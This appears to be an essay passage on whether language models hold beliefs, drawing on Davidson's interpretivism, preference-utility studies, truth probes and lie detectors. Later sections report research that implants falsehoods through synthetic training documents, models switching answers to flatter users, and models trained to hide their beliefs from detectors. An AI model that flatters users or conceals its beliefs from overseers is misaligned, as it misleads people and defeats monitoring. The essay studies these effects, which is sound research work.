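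The model has now denied a sentence and asserted it. An interpreter has at least five ways of making sense of this:

- The notice is advertising copy that the model drafted for the shopkeeper, so it wasn't asserting anything.
- The model believes that goldfish remember things for months, and said otherwise to please her.
- The two conversations involve two speakers who disagree about goldfish.
- There is one speaker with contradictory beliefs that it never puts together, like Davidson's man who believes both that he is bald and that he isn't.
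- The model has no belief about the memory of goldfish.

The two sentences fit all five, but the interpreter can continue the shopkeeper's conversation. She could ask, without mentioning memory, whether a goldfish can be taught to come to the surface when a bell rings. Suppose the model recommends ringing the bell before every meal for a few weeks, which makes sense only if goldfish remember the bell from one day to the next. If she then asks directly whether the notice is true and the model admits it is false, it was probably just writing copy. If it insists that the notice is true but still recommends the bell, either it is flattering the shopkeeper or it has not noticed that its two beliefs conflict.

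But if it answers that training is hopeless because the fish will have forgotten the bell by dinner time, then the claim on the notice is guiding its other answers, and the speaker in this conversation seems to believe that claim. The interpreter can then paste in the denial from the other conversation and ask which is right. A speaker with a mistaken belief should be able to compare the reasons on each side. If the model simply agrees with whichever claim it read last, however often she reverses them, the best conclusion is that it has no belief on the subject. It could still have other beliefs, since it may never waver on whether goldfish live in water.

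Goldstein and Levinstein think this kind of instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies, which correspond to two interpretations of the notice. The first is that each session produces a new agent. A model that writes poems with you on Monday and plays chess with you on Tuesday is in effect two agents, and the chess player wants to beat you but has no interest in poetry. The second is that the model has one stable goal across all sessions, such as pleasing the user, so changes in what it says are evidence that it is lying, not that it lacks beliefs.

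An interpreter can explain nearly any answer by supposing that the model thought the user would like it, much as Stalnaker's interpreter could make a handful of grass fit a wish to annoy a bear. This explanation can be tested if it predicts how the answers will change from one user to another. If the model tells people who sell goldfish bowls that goldfish have a three-second memory, and denies it to people who campaign against the bowls, it is probably trying to please them. If a spelling mistake in the question changes the answer in the same way, a wish to please the user doesn't explain the change.

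### Five hundred outcomes

Davidson wanted to base interpretation on a speaker's preferences between sentences, and researchers have collected preferences of roughly this kind from language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most of the experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the two options. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

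They then gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for some wavering, and chose the numbers that best fitted the model's choices under the formula

P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)] )

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability. If two outcomes have the same average utility, each should be preferred half the time. If the averages are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the one with the higher average should be preferred about 84 per cent of the time.

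The larger the model, the more accurately the formula predicted choices it had not been fitted to. Larger models also had fewer preference cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the triples that Mazeika and colleagues sampled were cyclic, whereas deciding every comparison by coin toss would make a quarter of them cyclic on average.

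Another result comes close to Jeffrey's averaging rule. The utility that larger models gave to "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" was roughly the average of the utilities they gave to victories by individual candidates, weighted by each candidate's chances. Nobody had told the models these chances. A model's choices can match this average only if they reflect something like degrees of belief as well as desires.

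These preferences persisted through many changes of wording. Mazeika and colleagues put the questions to GPT-4o and a smaller version of it in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and in the middle of long records of programming work, and the resulting utilities remained strongly correlated. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time. That is far better than chance when there are many paintings, but the utilities still leave many choices unexplained.

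When models had no clear preference, they often chose the same letter whichever outcome it stood for. GPT-4o tended to choose "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the rules forbid saying so, and point out that treating such answers as 50–50 makes the utilities fit much better. The better fit doesn't show that this interpretation is correct, because a slight bias towards one letter would produce the same improvement. Such a bias would affect the choice only when nothing else settled it, and averaging over the two orders would remove it. We could ask the same question about a shopper who always takes the left-hand one of two identical tins, and for an interpretivist there may be nothing further to find out in either case.

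Two other findings make it less clear whose preferences these are. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would exchange roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They fitted a curve of the form *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b* for each country, where *N* is the number of lives, and found the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves give equal utility. Yet the model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly. The denial and the choices support different interpretations, as the notice and the advice about the bell might. Davidson gives no rule for this case. We would usually trust a person's choices if making them required a sacrifice, but the model only chose single letters, and no lives depended on its answers.

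The other finding comes from role-play, in which Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while for Sanders and Donald Trump the correlation was only 0.13. The same weights can therefore produce quite different sets of preferences, each orderly enough to match what we know of the politician. This suggests that the utilities measured without a role-play instruction belong to the assistant character, or to the thread, at least as much as to the weights, though it doesn't show that they are unreal. But someone who says that "GPT-4o values" one thing above another should add that this applies when the model hasn't been asked to play someone else.

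### What an agent's work adds

Answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence of desire, because they have no consequences. Goldstein and Levinstein look for better evidence in what models do over many steps. They don't think lacking a body is a serious obstacle to having beliefs and desires, since a person who could act only by typing could still have them. In one study they cite, models played games in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. An older version of ChatGPT made more generous offers if it had previously been the responder.

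Coding agents provide longer sequences of action. When a fix fails its test, the agent tries something else. The natural explanation is that it wants to meet the user's specification and has beliefs about the state of the code. If the agent believes that a function is in one file and finds that it has moved, the interpreter can predict that the agent will search for it, without knowing anything about the computations involved.

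Goldstein and Levinstein mention three complications. The agent's goal comes from the user's instructions, the agent starts each session without memories of earlier ones, and training may have given it only a patchwork of tendencies that depend on the prompt. The origin of the goal seems the least important, since a plumber who mends a tap at your request still wants to mend it. Forgetting limits how long a belief lasts, but a person with severe amnesia still has beliefs, and an agent that keeps notes between sessions forgets less. The patchwork is the most serious complication, because an interpreter can ascribe a goal only if the agent pursues it by different means in different circumstances. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open, but they think it will be easier to answer for those who identify beliefs with internal representations, because researchers can examine everything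 inside a model, than for interpretivists, who have to rely on behaviour.

Others are more confident that models have beliefs. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) maintain that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They start from ordinary observations, such as that it answers questions and makes suggestions, and infer that it also has the mental states and abilities that normally accompany these. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) proposes that people's everyday habit of ascribing mental states gives some support to ascribing undemanding ones, such as belief and knowledge, to models unless there is evidence against it. It recommends more caution about consciousness. Lederman and Mahowald similarly stress that an interpretivist can ascribe beliefs to a model without supposing that it is conscious, or even intelligent.

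### Beliefs or quasi-beliefs?

These arguments will not persuade someone who thinks that being interpretable as a believer is not enough to be one. In the passages that Congdon quotes, Chalmers says that most philosophers think this. He proposes that a system has a *quasi-belief* that *p* if its behaviour is interpretable as that of something that believes *p*. An interpretivist would define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is only defining a new term. A programmer can then ask whether a model quasi-believes that it is writing code for Linux, which would explain the commands it uses, without first settling whether it believes anything.

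Chalmers admits that even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat, for example, has quasi-beliefs about where the walls are. Congdon complains that the term therefore doesn't capture the difference between a modern language model and ELIZA, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s. This is fair, although the two may differ in how many quasi-beliefs they have and how those quasi-beliefs are connected. ELIZA turned a user's statements into questions whatever they were about, so an interpreter could predict very little by ascribing beliefs about trains or goldfish to it.

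Congdon also objects that a single instruction can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs. If you tell it to play a villain, it will defend what it has just condemned, and he thinks that something so easily displaced is a prediction about the text, not a psychological state. This objection applies much better to values than to beliefs about facts, because a model playing a villain who plans to rob a bank still has to be right about when banks close. Chalmers thinks interpretation can start from a core of consistent answers, even if a model's answers on some subjects are too inconsistent for it to have quasi-beliefs about them.

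In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* (2026), DeVita argues more generally that interpretivism ascribes too much, because it gives psychological states to anything whose behaviour we can describe in psychological terms. By that standard, the chess computer Deep Blue "knows" how to play chess and a robot vacuum "wants" to clean. He says such words imply that the machine is in the same sort of state as a living creature, when it may be doing something quite different. He thinks quasi-beliefs are psychological in name only, and that someone who looks for them could miss whatever unusual states a model does have.

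Instead he proposes *cognitive graphs*, diagrams that relate a query, a store of information and an output. In what he calls a K-state, which resembles knowledge, the system uses the relevant part of its store to answer the query. A B-state, which resembles belief, adds a degree of certainty between 0 and 1 to the output. In a D-state, which resembles desire, the system ranks the possible outputs by how well they serve a goal and returns the best one.

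These diagrams avoid the word "belief", but anyone drawing one still has to interpret the model. To fill in the B-state for goldfish, she has to decide what the model's output means and how certain the model is, which she can't read off the probability of a word. She also has to decide whether the notice in the shop counts as an output of this kind. So DeVita's graphs also face the problem of identifying what the model holds true.

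His charge targets interpretivism rather than language models, since it would apply equally to a perfectly consistent model. An interpretivist can reply that "belief" never implied anything about neurons. This reply is stronger for Davidson than for Dennett, because Davidson also required a large network of other beliefs, which Deep Blue and the vacuum cleaner don't have. But it won't satisfy anyone who rejects interpretivism, as Byrne does. For them, even the best interpretation of a model might be only a useful fiction.

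### Is ChatGPT rational enough to think?

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, use an idea that Davidson shared to reach a conclusion about models:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational, because it does not respond correctly to its evidence.
2. Thinkers are by nature rational.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

Davidson would have accepted something like the second premise, so this argument is more awkward for his followers than DeVita's. They have to either dispute the premise about ChatGPT or explain how irrational something can be and still count as a thinker.

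Whether ChatGPT responds correctly to its evidence depends on what its evidence is. It could be everything in the training text, or only what is in the current conversation. A model that repeats the myth about goldfish may have been trained on the correction thousands of times, in which case it seems to be responding badly to its training text. But if the speaker is the conversation thread, its evidence may include only what the shopkeeper told it and whatever general knowledge it starts with.

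Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a related argument based on the work of the philosopher Grace Helton, who holds that a state is a belief only if the believer can revise it in response to strong counter-evidence. A model's weights normally stay fixed once people are using it, so it may seem unable to revise anything. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that models do learn within a conversation. A model given a few examples of a pattern continues it with new cases, and often does better with more examples. One study found that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, improved with further examples much as an ideal reasoner would. So the beliefs that could meet Helton's condition are the ones active in a conversation, not those stored permanently in the weights.

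This makes the first premise look too sweeping. Models respond correctly to some evidence, such as a failed test or a photograph of an empty field, and badly to other evidence, such as a confident user's false claim. People do the same, though perhaps on different subjects. Davidson's argument for the second premise supports only the view that a believer must be mostly rational, and the choices that Mazeika and colleagues recorded were mostly consistent. But consistency is not the same as responding to evidence, since a model could rank 500 outcomes without a cycle and still give way to every user who says that whales are fish.

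Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, reject the argument from rationality on different grounds. They suggest that language models may think only by association, as when the smell of chlorine makes someone think of a childhood holiday. Nobody calls that transition rational or irrational, yet it seems to be a kind of thinking. If purely associative minds are possible, Stoljar and Zhang's second premise is false, and so is Davidson's claim that charity is a condition of having thoughts. But a model that thought only by association would be unlikely to have beliefs in Davidson's sense, since he required a thinker to understand that a belief can be false. It would also be surprising if association alone could lead a coding agent to notice that a test had failed, trace the failure to a wrong assumption about a file and withdraw its claim about that file.

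## Can a model's internal states show what it believes?

An interpreter who asks a model about goldfish has only its answers as evidence. Researchers who run the model themselves can also record the numbers it computes while producing each answer, change some of them and run it again. Nobody has ever had evidence like this about another person. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, asks how to infer from these numbers what the model believes and wants.

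### A log of thoughts

Chalmers treats this as a form of radical interpretation, and distinguishes three starting points:

- *Behavioural interpretation* starts from what a system does. Chalmers puts Quine, Davidson and Dennett here, although this understates how much Davidson's interpreter relies on the surroundings.
- *Physical interpretation* starts from all the physical facts about a system, as Lewis does with Karl.
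- *Computational interpretation* starts from the program a system is running and the states it is in. For a language model, these facts include its weights, inputs, outputs and training history, and its activations, which are the numbers it computes for a particular input.

Chalmers also lets the computational interpreter use any relevant facts about the environment, in case externalists are right that content depends on them. Lewis never expected anyone to have all the facts about Karl, but the people who run a language model have nearly all the computational facts about it, so for them the task is practical.

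Chalmers would like interpretability researchers to build a *thought log*, a system that reads another system and lists its propositional attitudes as they occur. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgment, with a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move. A complete log is impossible, because anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. The log could instead cover only the currently active attitudes, or the most important ones.

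The log has to contain more than a list of active concepts, because *kill* and *humans* are active both in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". It also has to distinguish between attitudes, since a system that represents an earthquake may be predicting it or trying to cause it.

Chalmers draws on two long-standing philosophical tests for what an internal state represents. One is based on what the state carries information about, and the other on how the system uses the state. Researchers who studied the model Claude 3 Sonnet found a pattern of activity that occurred mainly when the input mentioned or showed the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified the pattern, the bridge came up constantly in Claude's responses. The pattern therefore passes both tests fairly well, though other bridges sometimes activated it too. Chalmers thinks neither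 test is sufficient alone, because the information test works well for perception but badly for abstract concepts such as addition, and the use test often leaves several interpretations open.

The Golden Gate Bridge isn't something a model can believe, so a better example of a belief comes from a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Researchers learned to read from its activations whether there was a black tile on square e4. When they changed the activations to those for a white tile, the network began to choose moves that suited a white tile.

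### How a truth probe works

To find a model's beliefs in general, researchers look for something inside it that distinguishes the sentences it takes to be true. The usual tool is a probe, a small separate program that sees only the model's activations. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, train one as follows:

1. They give the model 1,116 short sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", about half of them true.
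2. At one layer, which is one stage of the model's computation, they record the activations at the final full stop. By then the model has processed the whole sentence. In the model they mainly study, Llama 3.1 8B, this gives a list of 4,096 numbers for each sentence, *h*.
3. They subtract the average list, μ, and look for a list of weights *w* that makes *p*(true) = σ(*w* · (*h* − μ)) agree with the labels as closely as possible. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
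4. They test the probe on 478 sentences it has not seen, and then on other kinds of sentence.

We can think of each *h* as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and *w* as a direction in that space. If the probe is successful, true sentences tend to lie further along *w* than false ones. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random true sentence above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

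Testing a probe on new kinds of sentence matters because early probes looked better than they were. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported high accuracy, but their sentences contained no negations. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France". Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) recount in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

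Poulis and colleagues found that this failure depends on the layer. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on sentences without "not" was almost perfect on other such sentences but scored close to 0 on negated ones, because it consistently labelled true ones false and false ones true. A probe that detected only whether the city and country match would do this, since "Paris is not in France" is false but names a matching pair. In the middle layers, a probe trained the same way also worked on negated sentences.

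A probe trained on sentences that list two cities still did poorly on similar sentences that list five, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." It scored 0.57, while a probe trained on the five-city sentences themselves scored 0.82. The activations did carry information about which five-city sentences were true, but in a different direction. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact also turned the direction by almost a right angle. All the models in this study were small, and larger ones may behave differently.

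Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues got better results with a model about nine times the size of Llama 3.1 8B (*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, 2026). They trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, ethics and fiction (for example, that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor). A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

The same probes were nearly useless at detecting flattery. Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, then asked them again as a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. They paired cases in which the model switched to the user's answer with cases in which it kept its own. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55 at telling the two apart. A probe trained on all the kinds together, including flattery, did well on each of them. So a general direction exists, but finding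 it required examples of the kind of falsehood the researchers wanted to detect.

### Four standards for a belief

A probe can succeed without finding a belief, because an internal state may carry information that the model never uses, or may track something that merely resembles truth. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a state is more like a belief the better it meets four standards:

- *Accuracy.* It is mostly right on subjects where we would expect the model to be right.
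- *Coherence.* It respects logic and doesn't change when someone rewords the sentence. A model that accepts "The cup is to the right of the dog" should also accept "The dog is to the left of the cup".
- *Uniformity.* It takes the same form on different subjects, so that a probe trained on cities also works for plants.
- *Use.* The model relies on it in deciding what to write.

Herrmann and Levinstein compare the first standard to Davidson's principle of charity. They considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its evidence, which is closer to Lewis's version, but rejected this because it is hard to say what somebody should believe after reading most of the good writing on the internet. They admit that they included the third standard partly for our convenience. A model might represent truth differently for every subject, in which case it would in a sense have beliefs,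 but they would be very hard to find. So the counting sentences show only that one simple method has limits, and the models may still have had a view about German cities.

To illustrate use, they imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, then shifting its internal state for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state.

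Tests of whether models use truth directions have given less clear results. Ying and colleagues shifted a smaller model's activations along various truth directions while it answered factual questions, and measured how strongly it favoured the correct answer over a wrong one. Shifts along directions specific to one subject slightly strengthened this preference on average, but shifts along the general direction slightly weakened it. The researchers suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of the specific ones, and that a probe can read this mixture although the model doesn't use it.

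*Language Without Propositions* (2026) goes further and argues that models invent facts because nothing inside them represents a proposition as true or false. The probe results make this hard to believe for simple sentences about cities. But if the claim is only that truth has too little influence on what a model writes, then it is about how the model uses its internal states, which is where the evidence for beliefs is weakest.

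### Baking cakes at 450 degrees

Researchers can also give a model a false belief and test how far its effects reach. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 falsehoods in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as the claim that a golfer refused to move to a rival tour in 2022. Others were subtle technical errors, and a few were absurd, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The researchers compared three methods: stating the falsehood persuasively in the prompt, editing the model's weights directly, and training the model on about 40,000 generated documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, all written as if the falsehood were true.

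They then measured how deep each belief went in three ways. Take the false claim that cakes normally bake at 450 degrees Fahrenheit, when the usual figure is 350:

- *Generality.* Does the model use the figure when it writes code for a smart oven, or when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget?
- *Robustness.* Does it keep the belief when told that someone has trained it on something false and that it should reason from first principles? Does it hold out through four rounds of argument with another model?
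- *Internal representation.* Does a truth probe trained on general knowledge classify the claim as true?

Editing the weights worked badly throughout. Prompting did well on generality, and the probe usually classified the prompted claims as true and the real facts as false. But the prompted models often gave up the claim under pressure, while the models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. Giving a model longer to think made little difference. One model considered both 350 and 450 degrees, acknowledged that 350 was the common advice, and still chose 450.

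*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to combine the methods by training a model on documents that assume whatever facts its prompt lists. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model still gave up the beliefs when a user kept challenging them.

Models adopted the absurd claims less fully. One trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text. Davidson would have expected this difficulty, because a belief about gravity depends on many others, about orbits, falling and the length of a year, and no set of invented documents can replace them all. A simpler explanation is that the original training text repeated the real law far more often. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

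Although no actual cake played any part in implanting the belief, it is natural to call it a false belief about cakes, because the invented documents did not change how the model uses the word "cake" elsewhere. Davidson made the same point about the word "guanaco".

Slocum and colleagues also tried a stricter probe. They implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller model and searched for any direction that would separate the false ones from genuine knowledge. The probe identified most of the false claims, but it missed all of those about very recent events and three of the five about somewhat earlier ones. Even when the probe can distinguish a claim from genuine knowledge, that doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have been detecting that.

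### Who supplies the labels?

A probe takes only the model's internal states as input, but training it also depends on the experimenter's judgments about what sentences mean and which are true, so the method is not purely internalist. She labels "The city of Paris is in France" as true because she reads English and knows where Paris is. She also assumes that the model mostly agrees with her about cities, since otherwise her labels would be no guide to what it accepts. In doing so, she applies Davidson's principle of charity to activations instead of utterances.

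She hopes to detect an attitude also familiar from Davidson, that of holding a sentence true. At best, the probe shows which sentences the model holds true, but not what they are about. If two models were trained in the same way on identical texts, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth, they would have the same weights, and no probe could show which of them accepted sentences about H2O. Chalmers suggests that an interpreter who lacks facts about the environment could settle for narrow content, or use a description such as "the clear liquid around here".

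An experimenter might do without labels altogether. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a method that relies only on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each question, it gives the model one version that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No". After removing the average difference between the two kinds of ending, it looks for a direction that assigns them probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ so as to minimise the average of

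(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the method from making everything 0.5.

Suppose the best direction gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No" for some question, so the formula yields 0.01. The opposite direction gives 0.1 and 0.9, and the formula yields 0.01 again. The method can therefore sort the answers into two groups, but the formula doesn't identify which group is the true one. The interpreter who recorded all of Kurt's preferences backwards had the same problem. She had at least worked out "not" herself, whereas this method needs someone who already knows that "Yes" and "No" are opposites.

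Properties other than truth also behave consistently. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that "most Westerners believe this" satisfies much the same conditions, at least approximately. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) makes the same point about anyone whose opinions a model represents. In one experiment, the feature the method found seemed to track the opinion of a character called Alice, though it might only have tracked whether two words in the text were the same. Stricter consistency rules wouldn't exclude Alice's opinions, because they may be consistent too.

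*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) adds a different requirement by searching for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another, so that they all reflect a single concept. But that concept might not be truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that another feature may stand out more to the model, and that people may be unable to notice it.

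An unlabelled method could thus recover one or more consistent ways of dividing sentences into two groups. Like the programs that match Spanish words with English ones, it would not reveal what any of the sentences were about. To find out which division reflects the model's beliefs, a researcher has to test sentences whose truth she already knows. "Paris is in France" would show her which group is which, but not whether the division follows truth or Western opinion, since the two agree about Paris. To distinguish them, she needs a sentence that is widely believed but false, such as "Goldfish have a three-second memory", and she has to assume that the model does not believe it.

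So the method relies on the experimenter's knowledge of the environment, which supports Davidson's claim about evidence. An internalist can answer that the experimenter used Paris only to find the right state, and that what the state represents may still depend entirely on what is inside the model.

### Belief, acceptance and performance

Even with good labels, a probe may find something other than belief. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) raise the possibility that models only *accept* things, treating them as settled for some practical purpose. During a trial, a barrister may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. What she accepts guides what she says, fits with the rest of her case and may well be true, so it could meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. We can distinguish acceptance from belief only by changing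 the circumstances, because beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across settings, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede think present probes are much too coarse to detect this difference.

They would therefore start by studying behaviour, varying a model's training, instructions and prompts, the tools it can use and how much of the conversation it can see. They borrow the argument from neuroscience, where researchers studying weakly electric fish had applied electrical signals to the whole body. The researchers realised only after watching the fish hunt that such signals mostly came from other fish, while signals from prey covered a much smaller area. When they applied signals to small areas, they found a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

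In one study that Friedman and Duede recommend, models stated their views on matters such as banning single-use plastics, then chose between disposable and reusable cutlery. Both their stated views and their choices shifted after they debated the question or read about it.

The implanted falsehoods offer some support for putting behaviour first. An ordinary truth probe classified the false claims implanted by prompting as true, and only arguing with the models showed how weakly they held them. Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that behaviour alone could reveal stable beliefs in a model, partly because the models of 2024 did no long-term planning. That reason is much weaker now that coding agents do some.

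But behaviour alone may not show whether a model believes something or is playing a part. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that describing a situation to a model can change its beliefs or prompt it to play a part, and that the two are hard to tell apart. The models that switched to reusable cutlery might have changed their minds or taken on the role of someone persuaded. Friedman and Duede concede that behaviour can differ from belief, but reply that the finding is useful even if we describe it without mentioning beliefs. That may be enough for a company deciding whether to deploy a model, but it leaves open what the model believes, which is what a radical interpreter wants to know.

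Methods that examine a model's internal states can't yet reliably show what it believes. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and collected 8,916 of their answers. Many of the eight probes tested failed to pick out the falsehoods, especially when comparing right and wrong answers from the same character. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hide what they believed and checked the hidden beliefs against their written reasoning. Detectors based on activations or word probabilities did much worse on these models than on models merely told to lie. A judge that read the written reasoning did best, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up there.

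Friedman and Duede's distinction suggests an experiment that uses both kinds of evidence, although they warn that designing suitable data for a probe would be a research task in itself. In the shopkeeper's conversation, the experimenter could record the model's internal state for "Goldfish forget everything after three seconds" and then change one thing at a time. She might paste in a study of goldfish that learned to come to a bell, or say that the notice is now for a veterinary surgery. If the state changes with the study but not with the customer, it is behaving like a belief. If it changes with the customer, the model was probably only accepting the claim to write the notice.
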